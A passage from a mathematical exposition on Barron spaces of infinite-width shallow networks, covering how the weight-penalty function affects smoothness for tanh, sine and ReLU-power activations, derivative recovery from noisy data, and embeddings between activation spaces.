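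The space is the quotient of the Banach space of measures with finite cost by the subspace of measures that represent zero. Step 2 shows that this subspace is closed, so the quotient is also a Banach space.

For ReLU^s with s > 0, the choice of norm function φ has very little effect. Lu and Zhang show that with φ(r) = 1 + r^t, for any t ≥ s, the norm is between one and two times the usual norm, which has cost |a|(|w| + |b|)^s. We can rescale any neuron to any size |w| + |b| = λ > 0 by adjusting its outer weight a, and its new cost is then φ(λ)/λ^s times its usual cost. This ratio depends only on λ, so the new norm is exactly K times the usual one, where K is the infimum of φ(λ)/λ^s over all λ > 0. For ReLU itself, K is 1 for φ(r) = 1 + r, 2 for 1 + r², and e ≈ 2.72 for e^r.

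This argument requires homogeneity because it replaces each neuron with one of a different size that computes the same function. Tanh neurons of different sizes are not multiples of each other, so the way the norm penalizes size can change which functions belong to the space. A penalty that grows faster with size can force these functions to be smoother.

### How much should a steep neuron cost?

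The growth condition sets only a lower limit on the norm function φ. Since |tanh(z)| is less than 1, the constant φ(r) = 1 is already a norm function for tanh. With this choice, each neuron contributes to the norm in proportion to the size of its outer weight, regardless of its inner weights and bias.

The choice matters for a steep neuron such as tanh(100x), which rises from near −1 to near 1 around x = 0. It has outer weight 1, inner weight 100 and bias 0, so it counts as 1 if the norm includes only outer weights, and as 101 if the norm uses φ(r) = 1 + r.

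No other representation on [−1, 1] can lower the norm noticeably, because the function's height and slope bound it from below. A tanh neuron with outer weight a has absolute value at most |a|, so the total variation of any representing measure is at least tanh(100), which differs from 1 by less than 10^(−86). Its slope is at most |a||w|, so the |a||w| terms add up to at least 100, the function's slope at 0. The norm is therefore at least tanh(100) with φ = 1, and at least 100 + tanh(100) with φ(r) = 1 + r.

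Another way to control steep neurons is to exclude them. Bach's F₁ norm does this by allowing only neurons from a fixed compact set and measuring total variation over that set. For ReLU, changing the size of the set only rescales the norm, but for tanh it changes which functions belong to the space. For example, tanh(100x) has norm 1 if we allow weights of size up to 100, just as it does if we allow all weights, but its norm is infinite if we allow weights only up to size 10.

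To see why it is infinite, consider complex inputs. Since tanh(z) becomes infinite at z = iπ/2, tanh(100x) becomes infinite at x = iπ/200. A neuron with |w| at most 10 stays finite until the imaginary part of x reaches π/20, ten times as far from the real line. Every integral of such neurons is therefore analytic (equal to a convergent power series near each point) around iπ/200. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree wherever we can extend both, so no such integral equals tanh(100x), even on a short interval.

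| How the norm treats tanh neurons | Norm of tanh(100x) on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|
| Outer weights only, sizes up to 10 | infinite |
| Outer weights only, sizes up to 100 | 1 |
| Outer weights only, all sizes | 1 |
| Cost \|a\|(1 + \|w\| + \|b\|), all sizes | 101 |

E and colleagues object to the compact set because the weights of real networks do not generally stay inside a set fixed in advance. They also object that, within the set, the norm penalizes a very simple neuron as much as a complicated one, so error bounds based on the norm are loose for simple functions. Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding neural networks with reproducing kernel Banach spaces*, also consider the restriction to compact parameter sets a major limitation, because the parameter space of commonly used networks is never compact.

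The penalty |a|(1 + |w| + |b|) only partly resolves the complaint about simple neurons. It is much larger for steep neurons than for moderate ones, but not much larger for moderate neurons than for nearly flat ones. For example, tanh(x/100) never exceeds 0.01 on [−1, 1], yet its penalty is 1.01, while the penalty for tanh(x) is 2.

The compact set has advantages too. With any continuous activation function, as with ReLU, some measure attains the norm, and the integral and convex hull definitions agree. We also do not have to choose a norm function.

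Both approaches weight each neuron in the norm by a function φ(r) of its size r. Restricting sizes to at most R is like setting φ to 1 up to R and to infinity beyond it, whereas φ(r) = 1 + r rises gradually. The gradual version seems the better default for tanh, because a cutoff makes the norm of tanh(100x) jump from infinity to 1 as R reaches 100, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer one R over another.

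### Dividing each neuron by its cost

We can also put the cost into the neurons instead of the measure. We divide each neuron by its cost and measure functions by plain total variation:

f(x) = ∫ [σ(w·x + b)/φ(|w| + |b|)] dν(w, b).

Here ν is the measure from step 1 of the proof, so its total variation equals the cost of μ, and the norm of f does not change. For example, with φ(r) = 1 + r the steep neuron becomes tanh(100x)/101, and we need a mass of 101 to recover tanh(100x). Spek and colleagues use this division to pass from probability measures to signed ones, and they prove that it leaves the norm unchanged.

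Bartolucci and colleagues start from the divided form, multiplying each neuron by a "smoothing function" β(w, b) that corresponds to 1/φ. The integral converges for every finite measure exactly when, at each input x, β(w, b)·σ(w·x + b) is bounded over all neurons. This is again a growth condition, but for each input separately.

A stronger condition recovers the main advantage of a compact set. Suppose that σ and β are continuous and that, for each input, the divided neurons tend to zero as their parameters grow. Bartolucci and colleagues prove that the sum of a training loss and the norm then has a minimiser, provided the loss is convex and grows without limit as the prediction moves away from the target. They also prove that some minimiser is a finite network with at most as many neurons as data points.

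For tanh, the condition holds with φ(r) = 1 + r but fails with φ = 1. To see the difference, suppose we want f(−1) = −1 and f(1) = 1, and we minimise the average squared error plus 0.1 times the norm.

- If only outer weights count, the network 0.95·tanh(nx) brings the total arbitrarily close to 0.0975 as n grows. No network reaches this value, because the output of a tanh neuron is always strictly smaller than its outer weight. Making the neuron steeper always helps, and the limit is a function with a jump, which is not in the space.
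- With φ(r) = 1 + r, making a neuron steeper costs more, and the minimum exists. It is about 1.10·tanh(1.06x), with a total of about 0.245.

Weighting by size also gives a compact set of functions, without any limit on the parameters, because tanh(w·x + b)/(1 + |w| + |b|) tends to zero as |w| + |b| grows. We only need to add the zero function to the set.

If φ only matches the growth of σ, functions with bounded norm can converge to a function outside the space. The softplus function log(1 + e^z) is a smooth version of ReLU and grows linearly, so φ(r) = 1 + r is a norm function for it. With this φ, softplus(nx)/n has norm at most (n + 1)/n, which is close to 1 for large n, and it approaches ReLU(x) as n grows. ReLU is not in the space, because every function with finite norm has a continuous slope. This happens because large neurons do not tend to zero when divided by 1 + r. They do when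 divided by (1 + r)², and with φ(r) = (1 + r)² the bound on the norm of softplus(nx)/n becomes (n + 1)²/n, which grows without limit.

The divided form also gives a way to find lower bounds on the norm. Choose a signed measure ρ on the inputs such that

|∫ σ(w·x + b) dρ(x)| ≤ φ(|w| + |b|) for every neuron.

Integrating over the neurons shows that |∫ f dρ| is at most ‖f‖ for every f. The functional T used to prove that the hat has norm 6 on the whole line is of this kind. Spek and colleagues prove that when the divided neurons are continuous and tend to zero for large parameters and inputs, the best lower bound of this form equals the norm.

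### Average and largest cost without homogeneity

For ReLU, the p-versions of the Barron norm all agree, from the average neuron size (p = 1) to the largest (p = ∞). With the "1 +", the size of a neuron in these norms becomes |a|(1 + |w| + |b|). For the norm they define, E and colleagues state incorrectly and without proof that different p give different spaces, giving the failure of homogeneity as the reason. The discussion of the ReLU norm above repeated that mistake.

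The ReLU proof moved every neuron to size 1, which requires homogeneity. Without homogeneity, we can keep w and b fixed and adjust only the masses and outer weights. Suppose a measure π has average cost A > 0. We multiply the mass at each neuron by its cost divided by A, which keeps the total mass at 1, and change its outer weight from a to A/(1 + |w| + |b|), with the same sign as a. The two changes cancel, so each neuron's contribution to f stays the same. Every neuron now costs A, so the average, root mean square and largest costs all equal A.

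For example, we can write tanh(x) + tanh(9x) as an average of two neurons with mass 1/2 and outer weight 2 each. Their costs are 2·2 = 4 and 2·10 = 20. The average cost is 12, the root mean square is about 14.4 and the maximum is 20. After the adjustment, the masses are 1/6 and 5/6, and the outer weights are 6 and 1.2. Both neurons now have cost 12, and the function is the same because each neuron's mass times its outer weight is still 1.

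The argument requires only that a neuron's output be proportional to a, so it holds for every activation function and every norm function. Spek and colleagues prove a general version for every finite p. Their result for p = 2 implies that the Barron space is a union of kernel spaces for these activations too.

Without homogeneity, however, the distributions in this union have to range over neurons of all sizes, not only size 1, and the kernels have to use the divided neurons. For ordinary neurons, Li and colleagues prove only that the Barron space contains the kernel spaces of all distributions with bounded parameters and is contained in the union of the kernel spaces of all distributions.

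For tanh, the kernel spaces of all distributions together are strictly larger than the Barron space with φ(r) = 1 + r. Consider

f(x) = Σ 2^(−k)·tanh(4^k·x), with k = 1, 2, 3, ...

If we give the neuron with inner weight 4^k the probability 2^(−k) and outer weight 1, then f is the average of these neurons, and the mean square of the outer weights is 1. So f lies in one of the kernel spaces. But at x = 4^(−k), the k-th term alone is 2^(−k)·tanh(1), so f(x)/x is at least 0.76·2^k, which grows without limit as k increases. Every function in the Barron space with φ(r) = 1 + r is Lipschitz, so f is not in that space.

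## Does a higher price on large weights give smoother functions?

With φ(r) = 1 + r, every function in the tanh space is Lipschitz. A norm function that grows faster penalizes steep neurons more, so it admits only smoother functions, up to a limit set by the activation function.

The norm of the steep neuron tanh(100x) on [−1, 1] rises from 101 with φ(r) = 1 + r to 10,201 with φ(r) = (1 + r)². No other representation of this function gives a noticeably smaller value. The second derivative of a tanh neuron is at most 0.77|a||w|² in absolute value, and that of tanh(100x) reaches 0.77 · 10,000, so the |a||w|² terms of any representation add up to at least 10,000. The previous section showed that the |a||w| terms add up to at least 100 and the |a| terms to almost exactly 1. Since (1 + r)² = 1 + 2r + r², the norm is at least 1 + 200 + 10,000, up to a negligible error.

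### What k derivatives cost

Differentiating the neuron σ(w·x + b) with respect to one coordinate of x multiplies it by the matching entry of w and replaces σ by σ′. After k derivatives, σ⁽ᵏ⁾(w·x + b) is multiplied by k entries of w, so the result can be as large as |w|ᵏ times the largest value of |σ⁽ᵏ⁾|. An infinite network therefore has k bounded derivatives if φ grows at least as fast as |w|ᵏ.

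Lu and Zhang turn this into a theorem for inputs in the unit cube. It has two conditions:

- There is a constant C such that |σ⁽ᵐ⁾(z)| ≤ Cφ(|z|)/(1 + |z|)ᵐ for every z and every m from 0 to k.
- The ratio φ(r)/(1 + r)ᵏ never decreases as r grows.

Every function f with finite norm then has weak derivatives up to order k, all at most C‖f‖ in absolute value. A weak derivative is a function that takes the place of the ordinary derivative in the integration by parts formula. A function with a bounded weak first derivative can have kinks but not jumps.

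The proof bounds one neuron at a time.

1. Let r = |w| + |b| and u = |w·x + b|. An m-th derivative of the neuron is at most |w|ᵐ · Cφ(u)/(1 + u)ᵐ.
2. Since u is at most r and φ(u)/(1 + u)ᵐ never decreases, we can replace u by r.
3. The factor |w|ᵐ is at most (1 + r)ᵐ, which cancels the denominator. What remains is Cφ(r), the neuron's cost times C.
4. Multiply f by a smooth test function that vanishes near the boundary of the cube, and integrate by parts neuron by neuron. The bound Cφ(r) makes the double integral over inputs and neurons finite, so we may exchange the order of integration. The m-th derivative of f is then the integral of the neurons' m-th derivatives, and its absolute value is at most C times the cost of the measure. Taking the infimum over measures gives C‖f‖.

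All derivatives of tanh and sine are bounded, so choosing φ(r) = (1 + r)ᵏ gives k bounded derivatives for both activations. For ReLU^s, each derivative brings out a factor of w but also lowers the growth of the activation by one power, which offsets that factor. The usual penalty |a|(|w| + |b|)^s therefore already controls s derivatives.

Whether a larger φ gives smoother functions depends on how fast φ grows relative to σ. For the activation function σ(z) = e^z, the norm function φ(r) = e^r grows faster than any power of r, but the resulting norm does not control even the first derivative. For every n, the neuron e^(−n)·e^(nx) has norm at most 1, but its slope at x = 1 is n. With φ(r) = (1 + r)ᵏe^r, the norm controls the first k derivatives.

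### Why the weights need the extra powers

The condition on φ(r)/(1 + r)ᵏ is needed even for tanh, whose derivatives all vanish quickly for large inputs. For example, with φ(r) = 1 + r, the functions tanh(nx)/n have norm at most (n + 1)/n, but their second derivatives reach 0.77n. At n = 100, the norm is at most 1.01 and the second derivative reaches 77.

Lu and Zhang cite Heeringa and colleagues for the claim that φ(r) = 1 + r already gives k bounded derivatives if σ has k continuous derivatives and an integrable derivative of order k + 1. Tanh meets that requirement for every k, so the example above shows that the claim fails for k = 2. For k above 1, the original theorem also requires the weights and biases to come from a bounded set. Without that condition, the calculation of Heeringa and colleagues bounds the ReLU^k norm by an integral of (1 + |w| + |b|)ᵏ, which brings back the extra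 powers. If no neuron is larger than R, then (1 + r)ᵏ is at most (1 + R)^(k−1) times 1 + r, so φ(r) = 1 + r is sufficient, although the constant may be very large.

### A sine network whose slope has no derivative anywhere

Lu and Zhang show with a sine activation that one power of the weights can give one derivative and nothing more. Their function is

f(x) = Σ 26^(−i) π^(−1) sin(13^i πx), with i = 1, 2, 3, ...

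Each term is one neuron with weight 13^i π and no bias. With φ(r) = 1 + r, the total cost is

Σ 26^(−i) π^(−1)(1 + 13^i π) = 1/(25π) + 1 ≈ 1.013.

This is exactly the norm. The slope of f at 0 is 1, so the |a||w| terms of any representation add up to at least 1. At x = 1/26 every sine in the series equals 1, so f(1/26) = 1/(25π), and the |a| terms of any representation add up to at least 1/(25π).

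Differentiating term by term gives

f′(x) = Σ 2^(−i) cos(13^i πx).

This series converges to a continuous function that has no derivative at any point. Karl Weierstrass made functions of this kind famous in 1872. His proof covered sums of waves with amplitudes a^(−i) and frequencies b^i, where b is an odd integer and b/a is greater than 1 + 3π/2 ≈ 5.71. For a = 2, the smallest such b is 13. G. H. Hardy showed in 1916 that any b ≥ a > 1 is enough, so b = 2 would also work.

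Hardy's argument took about 15 pages. *Simple proofs of nowhere-differentiability for Weierstrass's function and cases of slow growth* (Johnsen, 2010) gives one that fits in a few lines. The proof averages f′ around a point x with a weight function that keeps the wave of frequency 13^i π and removes all the others. This average depends mainly on values within a distance of order 13^(−i) from x, and it is zero for every straight line. If f′ had a derivative at x, f′ would be very close to a straight line near x, and the average would be much smaller than 13^(−i) for large i. But the one remaining wave contributes 2^(−i)/2, which is larger than 13^(−i) by a factor of 6.5^i/2. The same comparison shows that f′ is not Lipschitz at any point, so f has no bounded second derivative on any interval.

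Functions in the tanh space with φ(r) = 1 + r cannot be rough in this way at every point, because they also lie in the ReLU space, where the slope of a function of one variable has bounded variation. The sine function f lies outside the ReLU space, which matters when the next section compares the spaces.

With φ(r) = (1 + r)^s, the i-th term of f contributes about 26^(−i)·13^(si) to the norm. The sum of these contributions is finite only if 13^s < 26, so f is in the sine space only when s < 1.27. The slope of f changes by at most a constant times h^0.27 over a short distance h, and by Johnsen's argument no larger exponent is possible. More generally, if s = 1 + θ with θ between 0 and 1, the slope of a sine neuron changes by at most 2|a||w|^(1+θ)h^θ over a distance h, so the norm limits how fast the slope of any function in the space can change. Raising the power in φ from 1 to 1 + θ therefore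 gives an extra θ of a derivative.

### For powers of ReLU, a higher price changes nothing

For ReLU^s, by contrast, every faster-growing φ, even e^r, gives the same space as the usual penalty, because the neurons can be rescaled (see the previous section).

For example, the neuron ReLU(100x) has inner weight 100, so with φ(r) = e^r its penalty is e^100. Written as 100·ReLU(x), the same function has a penalty of 100e ≈ 272. Any steep ReLU neuron can be rewritten this way without large inner weights, so penalizing large inner weights cannot exclude it.

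The space therefore always contains ReLU^s itself, whose s-th derivative jumps at 0 when s is a whole number, so no choice of φ can give more than s bounded derivatives. Lu and Zhang conclude that the activation function determines the space when it is less smooth than φ would allow. This is the case for ReLU^s with φ(r) = e^r, whereas for the sine with φ(r) = 1 + r, φ sets the limit because the sine is infinitely smooth.

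### Recovering derivatives from noisy data

A norm that controls derivatives is useful when we need a function's derivatives but have only noisy measurements of its values, because differentiation amplifies noise. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(100x) changes the values by at most 0.01, but changes the slope by up to 1 and the second derivative by up to 100.

The standard remedy adds a penalty to the fit. With data f^δ that differ from f by at most δ in root mean square, Lu and Zhang choose the network g of width n that minimises

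(mean squared misfit to f^δ) + λ(Σ |aᵢ|φ(|wᵢ| + |bᵢ|))².

Let rₙ be the error in approximating f by a network of width n whose penalty is no larger than that of f. If √λ is comparable to δ + rₙ, the distance between the minimiser and f is at most a constant times δ + rₙ, and the minimiser's penalty is bounded by a constant that depends on f but not on the noise. By the smoothness theorem, f and the minimiser both have k bounded derivatives, so their difference does too.

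A small function with bounded higher derivatives also has small lower ones. For example, if a function of one variable never exceeds ε and its second derivative never exceeds M, then its slope is at most 2√(εM), unless the interval is very short. The general version of this inequality gives an error in the m-th derivative of at most a constant times

(δ + rₙ)^((k−m)/k).

Suppose δ + rₙ = 0.01. The bound for the first derivative, ignoring the constant factor, is 0.1 if φ controls two derivatives and about 0.03 if it controls four. When m = k, the exponent is zero, so the k-th derivative stays bounded but may not converge.

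In *Function and Derivative Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks*, Li and Lu (2024) proved a bound with the same exponent for ReLU^k networks, measuring each neuron's size by |a|(|w| + |b|)ᵏ. The constant in the bound does not depend on the dimension d when approximating the function itself, but it grows like a power of d for the derivatives. The constant also contains the norm of f, which may be large in high dimensions.

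### The experiment

Lu and Zhang tested the penalty on randomly generated functions of one and five variables. Each target is a sum of ten Gaussian bumps exp(−γ(l·x − μ)²) with random coefficients, where l is a random direction and γ lies between 0 and 30. They sampled the target at 2,000 points in one dimension and 100,000 in five, and added noise at 20% of the data's root mean square size. They trained networks with the activation function sin(15z), using either no penalty or a penalty whose norm function was e^r or one of its Taylor polynomials of degree 1 to 4. The polynomial of degree k controls k derivatives, and e^r controls derivatives of every order.

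With this activation function, the fourth derivative of a neuron is (15w)⁴ times as large as the neuron itself. A neuron with outer weight 0.001 and w = 5 changes the function by at most 0.001, but its fourth derivative reaches about 31,600, compared with 2,700 at the centre of a bump with γ = 15 and height 1. This neuron contributes 0.006 to the norm's integral with φ(r) = 1 + r and 0.148 with φ(r) = e^r.

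The table gives the mean relative errors over 20 random runs for networks of width 1,000. Predicting zero everywhere would give a relative error of 1.

| Norm function | Function, d = 1 | Second derivative, d = 1 | Fourth derivative, d = 1 | Function, d = 5 | Second derivative, d = 5 | Fourth derivative, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.021 | 7.63 | 546 | 0.043 | 1.06 | 12.2 |
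| Degree 1 (1 + r) | 0.017 | 0.52 | 8.81 | 0.045 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Degree 2 | 0.017 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.065 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Degree 3 | 0.017 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.073 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Degree 4 | 0.020 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.078 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| e^r | 0.019 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

In one dimension the results broadly follow the theory. Without a penalty the network fits the function to within about 2%, but its fourth derivative is useless. Lu and Zhang note that some unpenalised runs gave acceptable derivatives and that a few very bad ones inflate the mean. The linear norm function reduces the error in the fourth derivative from 546 to 8.8, and e^r reduces it to 0.60. Most of this further reduction comes from moving from degree 1 to degree 2. An error of 0.60 is still large, so the network recovers the fourth derivative only roughly. The choice of norm function barely affects the first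 derivative, whose error is about 0.13 with all five.

In five dimensions, the linear norm function gives the best results of the five for the target function and all four derivatives. The faster φ grows, the worse the results. With e^r, the error in the function is nearly twice as large as without a penalty, and the error in the fourth derivative is only slightly smaller than that of predicting zero. Lu and Zhang attribute this to underfitting. A fast-growing φ restricts the weights so strongly that a network of this width cannot represent the target well. They recommend a slower-growing φ in high dimensions, or a wider network and longer training.

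The loss of accuracy may come from too much regularisation rather than from the shape of φ. Lu and Zhang set λ by the same rule for every φ, and e^r is never smaller than its Taylor polynomials, so the norm functions that grow faster also give a stronger penalty overall. Late in training they divided λ by the network's current cost when that cost exceeded 1, which offsets only part of the difference. Tuning λ separately for each φ would show which explanation is right. The experiment also uses a single noise level, so it does not test the predicted exponent (k − m)/k.

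The comparison without a penalty is a weak baseline too. In one dimension, the network of width 1,000 has 3,000 parameters for 2,000 noisy data points. Wang, Zhu and Zhang (2025) show in *Shallow Neural Network Yields Regularization for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* that the width can act as a regulariser. One of their methods limits the outer weights and adds neurons only until the misfit falls to slightly above the noise level. In their experiments, relatively small networks gave stable results for very noisy data. Lu and Zhang used only widths 500 and 1,000, and left the comparison with standard regularisation methods to future work.

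The synthetic targets also favour the method. Each bump is infinitely smooth and, like a neuron, depends on a single linear combination of the inputs. A Gaussian with γ ≤ 30 is a mixture of waves whose frequencies have a standard deviation of at most √60 ≈ 7.7, so in one dimension neurons of the form sin(15(wx + b)) can represent it mostly with weights |w| below 1. All the targets therefore have finite norm even with φ(r) = e^r. A target with a kink would have infinite norm under all five norm functions. Heeringa and colleagues point out that a continuously differentiable activation function produces only continuously differentiable functions when the average size of the weights is finite. The penalty would then round off the kink, and a faster-growing φ would penalise approximations of sharp bends more heavily.

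## Which activation functions give the larger space?

Each activation function has its own Barron space, and one such space often contains another. The tanh and sigmoid spaces are the same because we can build either kind of neuron from the other. For example, tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1 and 1 = 2·sigmoid(0), so we can replace the neuron tanh(w·x + b) with two sigmoid neurons, one with outer weight 2, inner weights 2w and bias 2b, and the other with outer weight −2 and zero inner weights and bias.

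Unless stated otherwise, this section uses the norm function φ(r) = 1 + r, with the usual r^s for ReLU^s. A tanh neuron of size r then counts 1 + r toward the norm, and the two sigmoid neurons that replace it count 2(1 + 2r) + 2 = 4(1 + r). The sigmoid norm of a function is therefore at most four times its tanh norm.

### Replacing each neuron by a network

Heeringa and colleagues prove a general version for Lipschitz activation functions A and B. Suppose that A is itself an infinite B-network with one input:

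A(z) = ∫ B(ωz + β) dγ(ω, β) for every number z,

where γ is a signed measure and K = ∫(1 + |ω| + |β|) d|γ| is finite. Then the space of A embeds into the space of B with constant K. The proof replaces every neuron at once.

1. Take a function f in the space of A and a measure μ that represents it. Putting z = w·x + b into the formula turns the neuron A(w·x + b) into an integral of neurons B(ωw·x + ωb + β).
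2. Multiply the masses that μ and γ give to (w, b) and (ω, β), and push the resulting product measure forward along the map that sends this pair to (ωw, ωb + β). This gives a signed measure ν on B-neurons that represents f.
3. The new neuron has size at most |ω|(|w| + |b|) + |β|, so it costs at most (1 + |ω| + |β|)(1 + |w| + |b|). Integrating shows that ν costs at most K times as much as μ, and taking the infimum over μ gives ‖f‖_B ≤ K‖f‖_A.

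The formula for A has to hold on the whole line, even though the inputs are bounded, because w·x + b can be arbitrarily large when w is large. In the tanh example, K = 2·3 + 2·1 = 8. This is twice the constant we found by counting directly because step 3 uses a rough bound.

The criterion covers any activation function that is an average of shifted copies of another, A(z) = ∫B(z − t)η(t) dt, and the constant is then ∫|η(t)|(1 + |t|) dt. For example, averaging the hat function over shifts between 0 and 1 gives a smoother bump, whose space lies in the hat's space with constant 3/2.

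Heeringa and colleagues also apply this criterion to tanh, written as an average of shifted arctangents. But the weights η(t) decay only like 1/t², so the integral of |η(t)|(1 + |t|) diverges and the criterion's condition fails. The inclusion still holds, because averages of shifted copies of arctan(2z) and arctan(z), with weights that decay exponentially, reproduce tanh exactly. The arctangent approaches its limits with a gap of about 1/z, while the gap for tanh shrinks exponentially, and the 1/z parts cancel in the combination 2·arctan(2z) − arctan(z).

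### Powers of ReLU form a ladder

Integrating a power of ReLU gives the next power:

ReLU(z)^(s+1) = (s + 1) ∫ ReLU(z − u)^s du, with u running from 0 to c,

for every z up to c. If the coordinates of x lie between −1 and 1, a neuron of size r has |w·x + b| ≤ r, so c = r is enough. Each replacement neuron has inner weights w and bias b − u, and its size is at most r + u. The total cost is therefore at most

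(s + 1) ∫ (r + u)^s du = (2^(s+1) − 1)·r^(s+1), with u running from 0 to r.

The original neuron contributes r^(s+1) to the norm, so the space for ReLU^(s+1) embeds into the space for ReLU^s with constant 2^(s+1) − 1. The constant is 1 for embedding the ReLU space into the step-function space, 3 for ReLU² into ReLU, and 7 for ReLU³ into ReLU².

The constant 3 is the best possible. On [−1, 1], the function ReLU(x)² has norm 1 in the ReLU² space, since it is a single neuron of size 1 and reaches the value 1. Its norm in the ReLU space is 3, by the same calculation as for x² on [0, 1].

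Larger and fractional steps work the same way, except that the integral for going from ReLU^t to ReLU^s has a weight proportional to u^(t−s−1). Going directly from ReLU³ to ReLU gives the constant 5, while going through ReLU² gives 7·3 = 21.

No two of the ReLU^k spaces are equal. Vaishampayan and Wojtowytsch show that for a whole number k, every function in the ReLU^k space has k − 1 derivatives, the last of which is Lipschitz. Functions in the ReLU^(k+1) space therefore have k continuous derivatives. The function ReLU^k does not, so it is not in that space. The inequality in their embedding statement is printed backwards. It bounds the norm for the higher power by the norm for the lower one, which cannot hold because ReLU has infinite norm in the ReLU² space.

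The inclusion of the ReLU² space in the ReLU space needs a bounded domain. On the whole line, ReLU(x)² grows quadratically, and no function in the ReLU space grows faster than linearly.

### Smooth activation functions inside the ReLU space

Taylor's formula around 0 builds a smooth activation function σ out of ReLUs. For |z| ≤ r,

σ(z) = σ(0) + σ′(0)z + ∫ [σ″(t)·ReLU(z − t) + σ″(−t)·ReLU(−z − t)] dt, with t running from 0 to r.

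Putting w·x + b in place of z turns a σ-neuron of size r into a ReLU network. The constant σ(0) costs |σ(0)|. The linear term costs 2|σ′(0)|r, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The neurons in the integral have size at most r + t, which is at most 2r. If V is the integral of |σ″| over the whole line, the total is at most

|σ(0)| + 2r(|σ′(0)| + V).

This is at most (|σ(0)| + 2|σ′(0)| + 2V)(1 + r), so the space of σ embeds into the ReLU space whenever V is finite. For the sigmoid the constant is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, and for tanh it is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. Heeringa and colleagues allow any expansion point, but for these two activation functions no other point gives a smaller constant than expanding at 0.

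The constants can be made smaller. For tanh, the exact replacement in an earlier section has path norm at most 3 + 2r, so a constant of 3 is enough. No constant below 2 works, because for large n the function tanh(nx) has tanh norm at most n + 1, but its slope changes by almost 2n in total on [−1, 1].

Li and colleagues needed the stronger condition that ∫|σ″(t)|(1 + |t|) dt is finite. They use the same replacement network for every neuron, so a kink far from the origin adds its distance |t| to the path norm. In the argument above, a neuron of size r uses only kinks with |t| ≤ r, so the factor 1 + r in the neuron's contribution to the norm is at least 1 + |t| for each of them.

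Under the stronger condition, σ must approach a straight line as z → −∞ and another as z → ∞. The function log(1 + z²) fails this condition because its slope tends to 0 while its values grow without bound. But its slope goes from 0 to −1, then to 1 and back to 0, so V = 4 and its space still lies in the ReLU space. The table compares the two constants for several activation functions, including GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU equal to z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

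| Activation function | Total change of slope V | Constant from Taylor's formula at 0 | Constant under the stronger condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| tanh | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Softplus | 1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| GELU | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| log(1 + z²) | 4 | 8 | condition fails |
| Sine | infinite | condition fails | condition fails |

Most activation functions in use meet the stronger condition, which gives smaller constants for them. In *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions*, Yang and Zhu (2025) list the sigmoid, GELU, Mish and Swish (z·sigmoid(z)) among those that meet it.

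With a small change, the argument also covers activation functions with kinks, such as SELU, which has a kink at 0. Heeringa and colleagues note that σ″ may be a measure, so each kink adds the size of its jump in slope to V.

### A separate replacement for each neuron

The criterion with γ uses one recipe for all neurons, but the ladder and the Taylor argument use recipes that depend on the neuron's size. Lu and Zhang prove a theorem that covers both, and it also allows the two spaces to have different norm functions. Let A have norm function φ_A and B have norm function φ_B. Suppose that for every (w, b) there is a signed measure μ_(w,b) on B-neurons, varying measurably with (w, b), such that

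A(w·x + b) = ∫ B(ω·x + β) dμ_(w,b)(ω, β) for all x in the domain, and

∫ φ_B(|ω| + |β|) d|μ_(w,b)| ≤ M·φ_A(|w| + |b|),

where M is the same for every neuron. Then the space of A embeds into the space of B with constant M. As before, the proof integrates the replacements against a measure that represents f.

The extra freedom matters even for simple functions. The hat function, used as an activation function, is bounded. A finite measure of hat neurons therefore gives a bounded function, so no single recipe γ can produce ReLU on the whole line. But for |z| ≤ r,

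ReLU(z) = r·hat(z/r − 1),

because the rising half of a wide hat looks like a ReLU. A ReLU neuron of size r thus becomes a single hat neuron with cost at most 3r, and the ReLU space embeds into the hat space. The hat is also a sum of three ReLUs, so on a bounded domain the two spaces are equal. The same holds for every continuous activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, provided it has at least one kink.

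A near-converse of the theorem is also true. Suppose the space of A lies inside the space of B. Both are Banach spaces whose norms bound the values of their functions, so the closed graph theorem gives a constant C with ‖f‖_B ≤ C‖f‖_A for every f in the space of A. A single A-neuron of size r has A-norm at most φ_A(r), so its B-norm is at most Cφ_A(r). To compare the two spaces, we therefore only need to know the B-norm of an A-neuron of size r.

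Which activation function gives the larger space does not depend on the number of inputs. A neuron depends on x only through w·x, which lies between −|w| and |w|, so a replacement that works for one input also works along the direction of w, with the same norm. Conversely, a replacement that works for several inputs also works for one, because setting the other inputs to zero never increases a neuron's contribution to the norm.

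### Why ReLU² needs more than ReLU

To build a tanh neuron from ReLU² neurons, we take Taylor's formula one order further. The remainder is an integral of ½·tanh‴(t)·ReLU(z − t)² and its mirror image. In the ReLU² norm, a neuron with inner weights w and bias b − t is multiplied by (|w| + |b − t|)², which can be as large as 4r². The replacement therefore contributes on the order of r² to that norm, while the original neuron contributes only 1 + r to the tanh norm. For ReLU^s, the mismatch is between |w|^s and |w|.

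Any way of replacing tanh(nx) with ReLU² neurons gives a norm that grows at least as fast as n². The second derivative of tanh(nx) reaches 0.77n², and a ReLU² neuron has second derivative at most 2|a||w|², so the ReLU² norm of tanh(nx) is at least 0.38n². Its tanh norm is at most n + 1.

For s above 1, the embedding therefore requires the weights and biases to lie in a bounded set. Heeringa and colleagues assume this, but Lu and Zhang leave it out of their summary, as explained in the previous section.

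Lu and Zhang's theorem removes the mismatch without bounding the weights. If tanh has the norm function (1 + r)^s, a tanh neuron and its ReLU^s replacement both contribute on the order of r^s to their norms when r is large, so a single M works for every neuron. For whole numbers s, the same holds for any activation function whose first s derivatives are continuous and bounded and whose derivative of order s + 1 is integrable. Using this norm function removes from the tanh space the functions that are too rough for ReLU^s.

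With the faster-growing norm function φ(r) = (1 + r)², the sine space also embeds into the ReLU space, with M = 3. Since |σ″| is at most 1 for the sine, by Taylor's formula a sine neuron of size r can be written as a ReLU network with path norm at most 2r + 3r². The next section covers this case because the sine spaces are closely related to Barron's original Fourier condition.

### Where inclusion fails

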